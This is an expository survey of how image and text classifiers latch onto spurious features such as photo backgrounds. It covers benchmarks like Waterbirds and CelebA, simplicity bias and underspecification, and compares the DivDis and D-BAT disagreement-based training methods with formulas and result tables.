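# Learning under spurious correlations and subgroup shift with disagreement and pseudo-labels

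## Spurious features, subgroups and why the labels may not settle the question

A spurious correlation is a link between the right answer and something that merely accompanies it, and a classifier that relies on this link can fail where it no longer holds. A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as the kind of bird in it. Classifiers are usually trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks from a large family of functions one with a low average loss on labelled examples. The loss is a number that grows with the error of a prediction. Using anything in the input that helps to predict the label lowers that average, whether or not it has to do with what the label means. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not in the data where people later use the classifier. The core feature defines the intended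 label in both places.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a collection of chest X-rays in which many images of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain used to treat it. A classifier can score well on this collection by detecting drains, but it will then do worse on untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis would be useful.

The labelled training data are the source data. The target data come from the setting where the classifier will be used, and they usually have no labels. Two families of remedies use these unlabelled target data. One trains several classifiers that all fit the source labels but disagree on the target data. The other trains on pseudo-labels, which are labels that a model has produced.

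### Four groups of birds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the standard test case, Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is the type of bird, waterbird or landbird, and the spurious feature is the background. In the training data, 95% of each type appear on the matching background. A group is all the examples that share one combination of label and spurious feature, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The 4,795 training images comprise 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. (An appendix by Lee and colleagues swaps the two bird types in these counts, but Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, identify the group of 56 as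 waterbirds on land.) The two small groups, where bird and background don't match, are called the minority groups.

An average over such data gives little information about the minority groups. The following invented numbers are for a test set of 1,000 images with roughly the same proportions as Waterbirds.

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 693 | 99% |
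| Waterbird on water | 240 | 234 | 97.5% |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Waterbird on land | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 965 | 96.5% |

The classifier is right on 96.5% of the 1,000 images, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is only 40%, for waterbirds on land. On a balanced set of 250 images from each group, the same classifier's average accuracy drops to 77.9%. A rule that uses only the background would score 94% on the original images, 50% on the balanced set, and 0% in both minority groups.

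Real networks behave much like this. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a common image network, on Waterbirds by ERM and measured 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% in the worst group. Training accuracy was 100% in every group, so the network had fit the minority images, but what it learned from them did not carry over to new ones. Keeping the network from fitting the training data perfectly did not help. With a strong penalty on large weights, ERM still averaged 95.7% but fell to 21.3% in the worst group, and with early stopping the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%. Judging by its worst group, the early-stopped network was close to a rule that uses only the background, which would average 95.0% in the Waterbirds proportions.

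Waterbirds is so small that validation and test sets with the training proportions would contain too few minority-group images to estimate performance on those groups accurately. Sagawa and colleagues therefore split each bird type equally between land and water in the validation and test sets, then weighted the four group accuracies by the training proportions to get the average. A plain average over the test images would be lower for the same network.

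### Subgroup shift

The change from the first test set to the balanced one in the invented example is a subgroup shift: the groups stay as they are and only their shares change. Lee and colleagues write the source distribution $p_S$ and the target distribution $p_T$ as two mixtures of the same components,

$$p_S=\sum_{d} w_d^S\,p_d,\qquad p_T=\sum_{d} w_d^T\,p_d,\qquad w^S\neq w^T,$$

where $p_d(x,y)$ is the distribution of inputs and labels within group $d$, and the weights $w_d$ are non-negative and sum to one. In the Waterbirds training data the weights are about 0.73, 0.22, 0.04 and 0.01.

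It follows that average accuracy on the target data is $\sum_d w_d^T a_d$, where $a_d$ is the accuracy in group $d$. A weighted average cannot fall below the smallest value it averages, so worst-group accuracy is the lowest average that any mixture of these groups could produce. This guarantee is the main reason to report worst-group accuracy, but it covers only the groups that somebody has defined.

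Subgroup shift differs from covariate shift and label shift, the two kinds of shift that statisticians most often assume. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of a label given the input stays fixed. Under label shift, the frequency of labels changes but the distribution of inputs given the label stays fixed. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (Cheng, Maity et al., 2025) argues that neither assumption suits a case where one part of the input, such as a patient's age, marks the group and another part, such as the symptoms, depends on the disease. It assumes instead that the distribution of the remaining features stays fixed given both the label and the group feature. This holds almost by construction in Waterbirds, where a waterbird on land looks the same in the training and test data. It is less certain in a hospital, where a new scanner might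 violate the assumption.

### Simplicity bias

The bird is clearly visible in every Waterbirds image, and it predicts the label better than the background does. Networks still rely on the background, and researchers commonly attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple functions.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured how simple a feature is by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A feature needs one piece if all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, and four if positives and negatives alternate in five bands. They generated data with one easy feature of the first kind and 49 banded ones, each sufficient on its own to predict the label perfectly. To find out which features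 a trained network used, they replaced a feature's values with values drawn at random from other examples, which destroys its connection with the label, and measured performance again. Randomising the easy feature reduced performance to chance, while randomising all 49 others together had no effect.

The networks could learn the banded features. When Shah and colleagues removed the easy one, the same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples. With the easy feature present, a wide network still relied on it even when the number of banded features was raised to 249. They also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer and two predictive features, one linear and one with three bands. Training makes the linear feature's weight larger than the banded feature's by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs, and the banded feature's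 weight barely moves from its random starting value.

Networks can prefer an easy feature even when it predicts the labels less well than a harder one. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the easy feature noisy, so that it could predict at most 95% of labels, and left the banded features perfectly predictive. The networks still used only the easy feature and got about 95% on test data, even after a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. Here the bias toward simplicity lowered accuracy even on the distribution the networks had trained on.

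Their image experiment, MNIST-CIFAR, stacks a handwritten digit from MNIST on a photograph of a vehicle from CIFAR-10. One class pairs the digit zero with cars, and the other pairs the digit one with trucks. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, although a network given only the vehicles reached 95.4%. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a ten-class version but describes it more cautiously, as evidence consistent with an extreme bias.

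How far this carries over to natural data is less certain. Shah and colleagues call it a hypothesis that spurious features in practice are the simple ones, and their datasets pair a very easy feature with much harder ones. The ERM network that got 60% of the worst Waterbirds group right must have used the bird to some extent, so the bias there is only partial.

An ensemble of networks trained from different random weights can improve accuracy by voting when its members make different mistakes, because the rest outvote one member's error. But if every member relies on the background, they all mislabel the same waterbird on land, and so does the ensemble. Shah and colleagues found that pooling predictions helped to some extent on the datasets they had built, but the ensembles still relied only on the simplest feature and were insensitive to every complex one. They suggest that when ordinary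 ensembles improve accuracy in practice, the gain comes from combining several simple, noisy features, such as colour and texture, rather than from learning complex ones such as shape. On a version of Waterbirds without minority groups in the source data, Lee and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 34.8% for an ordinary two-member ensemble, below the 50% expected from random guessing. They also trained networks independently on a toy problem with three informative inputs, and all settled on much the same blend of the three, which suggests that random starting weights give little variety even where no single feature dominates. DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, and the related D-BAT address this failure by making variety part of the training objective.

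### When no source label can decide

Waterbirds has only 240 labelled training images in which bird and background conflict, but methods that reweight groups can make them count for more. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) calls a correlation of this kind incomplete. In a complete spurious correlation, the spurious feature matches the label on every source example, so the minority groups have weight zero in $p_S$ and no reweighting factor can increase it. Statistical corrections have the same problem. The identification result of Cheng and colleagues, for example, requires both labels to have non-zero probability at every source input, which is not the case when every source image with a water background shows a waterbird.

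The general name for the difficulty is underspecification, a term that Lee and colleagues take from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A dataset underspecifies a task when several different functions fit it equally well. Lee and colleagues make this exact with a set of near-optimal functions. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the functions that a network can represent and $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ the expected loss of $f$ on the distribution $p$. The ε-optimal set is

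$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\mathcal{L}_p(f)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

Let $p$ be the source distribution and let the loss be the error rate. When the correlation is complete, the bird classifier and the background classifier both have zero loss, so both belong to the set even at $\varepsilon=0$. More source data, whether used for training or held out, will not remove either classifier, because the two give the same answers on it.

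With an incomplete correlation, the set shrinks as ε falls, though perhaps more slowly than one would expect. In the Waterbirds proportions, the pure background rule errs on 5% of images and leaves the set once ε is below 0.05. A classifier that gets every waterbird on land wrong and everything else right errs on only 1.2%. Average loss on the source data can exclude this classifier in principle, but only if one can measure and minimise the loss to within about a percentage point. Incomplete and complete correlations are therefore mathematically distinct, but in practice a nearly complete correlation can be almost as hard as a complete one.

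In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained multiple models that were similarly accurate on data like the training data but behaved differently on other data. They used the number of such models to indicate how underspecified a task was. They conclude that validation on data like the training data is not a reliable way to choose a model for shifted data. They add that a good score on shifted data may be luck, when a hidden bias of the training procedure happens to suit the task.

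### What unlabelled target data adds

Lee and colleagues explain their proposal with cows and camels. In the source data all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand, and one classifier that goes by the animal and another that goes by the ground are both perfect. An unlabelled picture of a cow in the desert separates them, because they now give different answers. Each candidate classifier is a hypothesis about what the labels mean. (In methods that train several hypotheses together, each is often a head, a separate output layer on a shared network.)

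The formal version treats two near-optimal functions as the same if they agree on every image in the unlabelled target set. Even if $\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}$ is infinite, its functions can produce at most $2^n$ distinct labellings of $n$ images with two possible labels. Using the target set also focuses the comparison on differences that matter in use, since there is no need to separate two hypotheses that differ only on images nobody will ever see.

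When animal and background are completely correlated in the source data, source labels and unlabelled target images cannot show which hypothesis is right. Suppose two people work with the same images, but one wants to classify animals and the other backgrounds. Their source labels are identical, and so are their unlabelled target images. Any procedure that uses only these data must return the same classifier to both, so it will give one of them the wrong answer for every cow in the desert. A preference for simple functions does not solve this, because it makes the same choice for both people. Choosing correctly requires more information, but it may not take much. In this example, a single label for the cow in the desert is enough, provided that one of the hypotheses is the animal classifier.

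Unlabelled data can separate hypotheses only if they contain images on which the core and the spurious feature point to different labels. The share of such images in the target data is the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues define it for any number of features $C_1,\dots,C_F$, each regarded as a function that assigns a label to an input:

$$r=\Pr_{x\sim p_T}\left[\,C_i(x)\neq C_j(x)\ \text{for some } i,j\,\right].$$

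With two features, $r$ is the combined target weight of the minority groups. It is 0.06 in the invented table and 0.5 in the Waterbirds test set. At $r=0$, the target data don't help answer this question. A classifier that follows the spurious feature perfectly has a target accuracy of $1-r$, so at a mix rate of $r=0.1$ its target accuracy is 90% but its worst-group accuracy is zero.

One direction of conflict can be more common than the other. In the Waterbirds version that Daniels and colleagues use, landbirds on water make up about 0.4 of the target data and waterbirds on land about 0.1. In their version of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, dark-haired women make up 0.49 and blond men 0.01. Lee and colleagues use the similar phrase "mix ratio" for a different quantity, which describes the source data. A mix ratio of 0 means that the correlation is complete in the source data, and 1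 means that the source data looks like the target data.

### The datasets

This literature repeatedly uses three benchmarks with incomplete correlations. Sagawa and colleagues defined the groups, and the last column gives their results for ERM with standard settings.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest group | Average / worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
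| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% / 60.0% |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% / 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral to another | Negation words such as "never" | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation | 82.5% / 65.7% |

Waterbirds also has 1,199 validation and 5,794 test images, by the count in *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023).

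Lee and colleagues made the complete-correlation (CC) versions by deleting the minority groups from the source data but not the target data, so the source data in Waterbirds-CC contains only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. CelebA-CC refers to different tasks in different papers. Lee and colleagues use four new pairs of attributes, including wavy hair with high cheekbones, while Daniels and colleagues keep hair colour and gender and train on blond women and dark-haired men. For MultiNLI, Daniels and colleagues merge entailment and neutral into one label, and every contradiction in the source data contains a negation word. Scores on these tasks are not comparable between the two papers.

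In MNIST-CIFAR, the digit and the vehicle are completely correlated in the source data from the outset. The target set includes the pairings missing from the source data, such as a zero with a truck, and the vehicle counts as the core feature.

In Camelyon17, the shift comes instead from whatever differs between one hospital's slides and another's. The dataset has no deliberately added spurious feature and no list of groups to check. A classifier must sort patches of lymph-node tissue into tumour and normal. There are 455,954 labelled source patches and 600,030 unlabelled patches from a hospital absent from the source data.

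## Training hypotheses to disagree on unlabelled target data

A picture of a cow in the desert can separate two hypotheses only if both have been trained, and ordinary training tends to return the same one each time. Two methods from early 2022 address this by adding a loss term that compares the hypotheses' predictions on unlabelled images. DivDis (Lee and colleagues) trains several heads together and pushes their predictions toward statistical independence. D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), from *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022), trains models one after another and lowers each new model's loss when its predictions differ from those of the earlier models.

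### DivDis: independent heads

In DivDis, a shared network turns each image into a list of features, and two or more heads turn these features into label probabilities. Every training step uses one batch of labelled source images and one batch of unlabelled target images. On the source batch each head has the usual cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. Two identical heads could minimise this loss equally well, so DivDis also compares the heads on the target batch, by the mutual information between their predictions:

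$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MI}}(f_i,f_j)=\sum_{a,b}q_{ij}(a,b)\,\log\frac{q_{ij}(a,b)}{q_i(a)\,q_j(b)}.$$

Here $q_i(a)$ is the share of target images to which head $i$ assigns label $a$, and $q_{ij}(a,b)$ is the share to which head $i$ assigns $a$ and head $j$ assigns $b$. Lee and colleagues' published code uses probabilities instead of hard labels so that gradient descent can adjust them smoothly. It multiplies the two heads' probabilities for each image and averages the products over the batch. The sum is zero when the two heads' labels are statistically independent.

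Suppose two heads each label half of the target images waterbirds and the other half landbirds. If they agree on every image, their mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69. If the second head splits the first head's waterbirds evenly between the two labels, and does the same with its landbirds, the mutual information is zero. If the heads disagree on every image, it is about 0.69 again, because one head's label still determines the other's.

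Lee and colleagues prefer independence to plain opposition because two classifiers can disagree on every target image and still rely on the same feature. For example, if a classifier uses only the background, a copy with every answer flipped, which they call an adversary, also depends only on the background. A loss that favoured disagreement would give this pair the best possible score, but mutual information gives it the worst, the same as for two identical heads.

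Independence has a trivial solution of its own. A head that answers "landbird" for every target image is independent of any other head, since a constant carries no information. DivDis therefore has an optional third term that compares each head's label frequencies on the target data with a distribution $p(y)$ chosen by the user:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}(f_i)=\sum_a q_i(a)\log\frac{q_i(a)}{p(a)}.$$

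If the user expects source and target to have similar label frequencies, they can set $p(y)$ to the source frequencies. The choice need not be exact. On ordinary Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues still got a worst-group accuracy close to 80% with a value as low as 0.1. However, the term does not rule out every trivial solution. When $p(y)$ is balanced, a head that gives each label probability one half on every target image has zero loss on both target terms. Only the source loss discourages this, and only to the extent that target images share features with source images.

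The full objective is

$$\sum_i\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{xent}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MI}}(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}(f_i),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{xent}}$ is the cross-entropy on source data and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. Lee and colleagues used $\lambda_1=10$ for most tasks with complete correlations and 1,000 for the text task. A training step costs about twice as much as an ERM step, because the network processes two batches, and extra heads add little. Afterwards DivDis keeps one head and discards the rest, by default on the evidence of 16 target labels.

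### D-BAT: contradicting a finished model

D-BAT starts with a model $h_1$ trained by ERM. A second model $h_2$, a separate network with no shared layers, then trains on the source labels while $h_1$ stays fixed. For two classes its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_S}\big[\ell(h_2(x),y)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_T}\big[-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)\big)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two models give to the positive class on an unlabelled image, and $\alpha$ is a weight. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that two labels differ if one draws each independently from one model's prediction. If $p_1=0.9$, the term is 1.71 when $p_2$ is also 0.9, 0.69 when $p_2$ is 0.5, and 0.20 when $p_2$ is 0.1.

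With more than two classes, D-BAT treats the class predicted by one of the two models as positive and all others as negative. It trains a third model to disagree with both earlier ones by averaging the pairwise disagreement terms. Each term depends on a single image, so it can be used with small batches. Pagliardini and colleagues consider this a practical advantage over DivDis, which estimates mutual information and so needs many images at once.

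They derive the loss from discrepancy, a quantity in the theory of domain adaptation that measures how far two models can differ on new data. Let $\mathcal{H}_S^*$ be the set of models with the lowest possible source loss, and let $L_T(h,h')$ be the expected loss on the target data when $h$ predicts and $h'$ supplies the labels. Assume that at least one model in $\mathcal{H}_S^*$ is also optimal on the target data. Nobody knows which one it is, but the target error of $h_1$ cannot exceed its error against the worst candidate:

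$$L_T(h_1,h_{\mathrm{true}})\le\max_{h_2\in\mathcal{H}_S^*}L_T(h_1,h_2).$$

The usual definition of discrepancy takes the maximum over all models. Restricting the maximum to models that fit the source data gives a tighter bound. The maximising $h_2$ is then a model that fits the source labels and otherwise disagrees with $h_1$ as much as possible. To make this objective trainable, D-BAT minimises a measure of agreement instead of maximising disagreement, and replaces the requirement that $h_2$ be optimal on the source data with the ordinary source loss.

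The bound limits how wrong $h_1$ may be, but it doesn't show that $h_2$ is a good classifier. Pagliardini and colleagues address this with a theorem about a simplified case, in which two binary features, such as colour and shape, both match the label on all source data. If $h_1$ follows colour, the $h_2$ that minimises the D-BAT loss follows shape. The proof assumes that colour and shape conflict on every unlabelled example. If the target set also contains examples where they match, the loss pushes $h_2$ both towards and away from shape, as the toy task below shows.

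Pagliardini and colleagues found that training the models simultaneously was unstable, and they advise against it. In their two-dimensional example, it gave two relatively simple boundaries, but both were more complex than those from sequential training, so the simplest boundary was missed. The simplest solution is worth keeping because nobody knows in advance which feature is spurious, and it may be the right one.

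A poor choice of unlabelled data can also create a new shortcut. If source and unlabelled images are easy to tell apart, $h_2$ can agree with $h_1$ on images that look like source data and disagree with it on all others, without learning any new feature. Large networks learn such shortcuts more easily, which is one reason Pagliardini and colleagues give for the wide range of $\alpha$ in their experiments, from 1 to $10^{-6}$.

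### The two losses on four quadrants

Lee and colleagues illustrate DivDis with points in a square. All source points of class 0 lie in the top-left quadrant, and all source points of class 1 lie in the bottom-right. The target points fill all four quadrants, and their true label depends only on whether they lie left or right of the centre. Three straight boundaries fit the source data perfectly: one vertical, one horizontal and one diagonal. Their predictions differ only in the top-right and bottom-left quadrants, which have no source labels.

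The table pairs the top–bottom rule with three other possible hypotheses and gives the mutual information and disagreement rate for each pair. The last two columns are for a different set of unlabelled points, which lie only in the two ambiguous quadrants.

| Partner of the top–bottom rule | Mutual information, four quadrants | Disagreement, four quadrants | Mutual information, two quadrants | Disagreement, two quadrants |
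|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same rule | 0.69 | 0% | 0.69 | 0% |
| Diagonal | 0.13 | 25% | 0 | 50% |
| Left–right (correct) | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 100% |

If the unlabelled target data covers all four quadrants, minimizing mutual information and maximizing disagreement both select the left–right rule. If it covers only the two ambiguous quadrants, maximizing disagreement still selects that rule, but minimizing mutual information selects the diagonal.

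Pagliardini and colleagues ran the two-quadrant version, confirmed this pattern with the DivDis code, and concluded that mutual information is theoretically the wrong measure of diversity. They describe their setup as identical to that of Lee and colleagues, but the target points in the original task cover all four quadrants, where mutual information works. Their criticism is therefore correct for the data they used but not for the original task. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, that both methods are highly sensitive to the make-up of the unlabelled data.

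During training on the four-quadrant task, both DivDis heads started close to the ERM solution. For about the first 100 steps, the source loss fell while the mutual information rose. The heads then separated, and one reached a much higher target accuracy than ERM. With 20 linear heads, the boundaries spanned the range of straight lines consistent with the source data, including the diagonal. DivDis also found the left–right rule when Lee and colleagues added noise to the horizontal coordinate, which gave this rule some error on the source data and made it harder to learn.

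D-BAT faces a conflict on the four-quadrant data. Say $h_1$ has learned the top–bottom rule and is certain of its answers. In the top-right and bottom-left quadrants $h_2$ is free to contradict it, and the result there is the left–right rule. In the bottom-right quadrant, however, the source labels call for class 1, while the disagreement term favours class 0. Half of the source points and a quarter of the target points lie in this quadrant. If $h_2$ can choose its prediction separately in each quadrant, its loss there is

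$$-\tfrac12\log p_2-\tfrac{\alpha}{4}\log(1-p_2),$$

which is smallest at $p_2=1/(1+\alpha/2)$. At $\alpha=1$ the second model still gives the right label but with a probability of only two thirds. Above $\alpha=2$ it gives the wrong label on data for which it has the answers.

In this small example, a count of errors and disagreements would switch at the same value of $\alpha$ as the logarithmic loss. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such a match holds generally. A surrogate is a smooth loss that stands in for a count, and it is Bayes consistent if driving it to its optimum over all functions also drives the count to its optimum. Marchant and colleagues prove that two related disagreement losses from other groups are not Bayes consistent in general. For the D-BAT loss, they report only that a formal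 guarantee is missing.

The outcome also depends on what $h_1$ has learned. According to Lee and colleagues, existing methods learn the diagonal on this task. The left–right and top–bottom rules each disagree with a diagonal $h_1$ on half of the ambiguous points. A jagged rule that reverses the diagonal inside the two ambiguous quadrants disagrees with $h_1$ on all of them, but it is again a flipped copy that relies on the same comparison of the two coordinates. D-BAT's loss is lower for this rule, and only the network's bias towards simple boundaries makes the network less likely to learn it. In the tests of D-BAT with complete correlations, one feature was clearly the easiest, so $h_1$ relied on it alone and the problem was less likely to arise.

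### Diversity without target data

DivDis and D-BAT compare outputs on unlabelled images. Earlier, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, made models differ using only the labelled source data. Their method compares the models' input gradients. An input gradient measures how much a model's top score would change with a small change to each part of the input, so it indicates which features the model uses. The method adds a penalty $\lambda\,\nabla g_i(h)\cdot\nabla g_j(h)$ for each pair of models $g_i$ and $g_j$ at each training point $h$, where $h$ may be the image itself or features from a shared extractor. The source labels fix the models' predictions at the training points, but the models have different gradients, so their predictions differ more at inputs farther from these points. This method needs no target data before training. However, images have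 so many dimensions that two models can have gradients at right angles and still use the same object. *Predicting is not Understanding* tries to correct this by penalising the squared cosine of the angle between gradients and by keeping each gradient close to the directions in which natural images vary.

The three methods have all been tested on a dataset of collages that Teney and colleagues built. Each image has four blocks, one each from MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10, and every block predicts the label perfectly in the source data. Each of the four test sets keeps one block informative and randomises the others. The score for a block is the accuracy of the best model in the collection on that block's test set, and chance is 50%.

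| Method | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with only that block informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 ordinary networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Gradient penalty, 8 models | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| Gradient penalty, 96 models | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |

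*Predicting is not Understanding* says that DivDis and D-BAT train only two models and would do badly on a task with four signals. Lee and colleagues' four-head result partly addresses this criticism. DivDis found three of the four blocks with far fewer parameters than the gradient method, but its best head for CIFAR-10 was barely better than guessing. DivDis also had access to unlabelled collages in which the four blocks varied independently, while the gradient method did not.

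The gradient method did much worse on larger images. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the collages, their own implementation of the method with 16 models found only the MNIST block, while DivDis with four heads reached 73.0% on SVHN and 69.2% on Fashion-MNIST. Pagliardini and colleagues also had trouble with the method on a simpler two-digit task, where pairs of models either lost accuracy or gained little from the harder digit. They acknowledge that more models might have helped.

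### Results with complete correlations

The original DivDis and D-BAT results date from 2022 and come from mid-sized networks. The largest network that Pagliardini and colleagues trained for D-BAT was a ResNet-50. These results don't show how well either loss works on much larger pretrained models.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, where the source data contain no minority groups, and used the original validation images, without labels, as target data. They compared DivDis with Group DRO and JTT (Just Train Twice), two methods for milder correlations. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group in the source data, and JTT retrains with more weight on the examples that a first model got wrong.

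| Method | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC |
|---|---|
| ERM | 7.0% |
| JTT | 26.5% |
| Gradient penalty, two models | 33.4% |
| Ordinary ensemble of two | 34.8% |
| The same ensemble, with the better member chosen from target labels | 36.0% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% |
| DivDis without the label-frequency term | 77.5% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The most informative control is the ensemble with target labels, which used the same kind of labels to choose a member as DivDis used to choose a head. It gained only about one point from them because neither member had learned to recognize the bird well, so the advantage of DivDis must come from the training stage. JTT and Group DRO could not do well because there were no minority examples to reweight. One ERM network scores 7.0%, while an ensemble of two scores 34.8%. Pooling two such networks should not help that much, so the two baselines probably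 differ in their training settings.

Leaving out the label-frequency term cost about five points on Waterbirds-CC and about four on MultiNLI-CC, where full DivDis reached 71.5% in the worst group and the best alternative 40.5%. On the four CelebA-CC tasks the results were less uniform:

- With "mouth slightly open" as the label and lipstick as the spurious feature, DivDis reached 85.6%, and the best alternative 59.3%.
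- With "attractive" as the label and smiling as the spurious feature, the figures were 68.5% and 61.3%.
- With heavy make-up as the label and big lips as the spurious feature, they were 73.5% and 49.3%.
- With wavy hair as the label and high cheekbones as the spurious feature, DivDis reached only 67.1%, below both Group DRO at 83.7% and plain ERM at 71.9%.

In the wavy-hair task, ERM's worst-group accuracy was already well above chance, so it had presumably learned a good deal about hair. Training two heads to disagree helps less when the ERM solution already uses the core feature, and it may make that solution worse.

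DivDis and D-BAT were both tested on MNIST-CIFAR, but with different data and networks, so their results are only roughly comparable. When digit and vehicle were completely correlated in the source data, DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy on the vehicles, while ERM, Group DRO and JTT all stayed at 50%. The other methods caught up as Lee and colleagues added more source images in which digit and vehicle conflict. D-BAT reached 73.3% on its version of the task.

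Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on two more datasets with complete correlations. In Colored-MNIST, each digit has its own colour in the source data and a random colour in the test data. The other dataset stacks the digit zero or one on a coat or a dress, with the clothing as the core feature. They took the unlabelled data either from the test distribution or from a different one. For the different distribution, the vehicle task used photographs of frogs, cats and other CIFAR-10 classes but no cars or trucks. The table gives average test accuracy for the better of two models.

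| Dataset | ERM | D-BAT, unlabelled data like the test data | ERM, second setup | D-BAT, unlabelled data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | 12.3% | 90.2% | 27.1% | 90.1% |
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | – | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 80.3% | 88.8% |

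(The second setup of Colored-MNIST has only five digits to classify, which explains the higher ERM figure.)

For coloured digits, unlabelled images of the wrong objects worked almost as well as images of the right ones, but for vehicles they preserved only about a third of the gain. Training $h_2$ to disagree with a digit classifier on pictures of frogs pushes it away from relying on the digit, but gives it little guidance about how to tell a car from a truck. All these scores also depend on identifying the better model, which Pagliardini and colleagues did with labelled validation images. In the synthetic datasets, the spurious feature was random in those images, as it was in the test images.

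### Results on ordinary benchmarks and hospital images

The D-BAT gain on Waterbirds, from 86.0% to 88.7%, is not comparable to the much larger DivDis gain on Waterbirds-CC. D-BAT was trained on the ordinary version of Waterbirds, which includes minority groups, and its figures are average accuracies, not worst-group ones.

DivDis has less impressive worst-group results on the ordinary benchmarks, where some minority examples are available in training, than on those with complete correlations. When hyperparameters were tuned on group labels, JTT, a reweighting method, outperformed DivDis on both datasets, with 86.7% against 85.6% on Waterbirds and 81.1% against 55.0% on CelebA. Lee and colleagues emphasise instead that DivDis loses less accuracy when no group labels are available for tuning.

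A DivDis user also has to choose one head instead of averaging them all. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) later reported that the best DivDis model had an accuracy of 87.2% on Waterbirds, while the ensemble of all the DivDis models had only 78.3%. One would expect this gap from the objective, because if one head has learned the bird and another the background, averaging them brings the background back into the prediction.

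Office-Home contains 65 kinds of everyday objects in four styles. Pagliardini and colleagues trained models on product photographs and clip art and tested them on real-world photographs. A single D-BAT model differed from an ordinary model by no more than the variation between runs. Pooling two D-BAT models gave 52.7% accuracy, compared with 52.0% for two ordinary ones. Disagreement thus helped little on this dataset, where no single spurious feature dominates as the background does in Waterbirds.

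Both methods got their best results on natural data with Camelyon17. Lee and colleagues measured 90.4% accuracy for DivDis on tissue from the test hospital. They took their comparison figures from *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021). Noisy Student, a form of self-training that adds noise to the student's training, reached 86.7%. Plain pseudo-labelling reached 67.7%, with a spread of 8.2 points between runs, and FixMatch, which combines pseudo-labels with image augmentation, reached 71.0%. CORAL and DANN, which align the features of source and target data, reached 77.9% and 68.4%.

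Differences in data and training complicate this ranking. DivDis used the benchmark's unlabelled validation images, which come from a different hospital than the test images, while the other methods had unlabelled images from the test hospital. This made DivDis's task harder, but it normally selects its head with a few target labels, which the other methods did not have. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* reports 70.8% for plain ERM and 82.0% for ERM with colour changes that imitate differences in staining, and ERM in the D-BAT experiments got 80.3%. Changing the training recipe can therefore add more than ten points, about as much as D-BAT's whole gain. The fairest comparison for D-BAT is with the ERM models that Pagliardini and colleagues trained.

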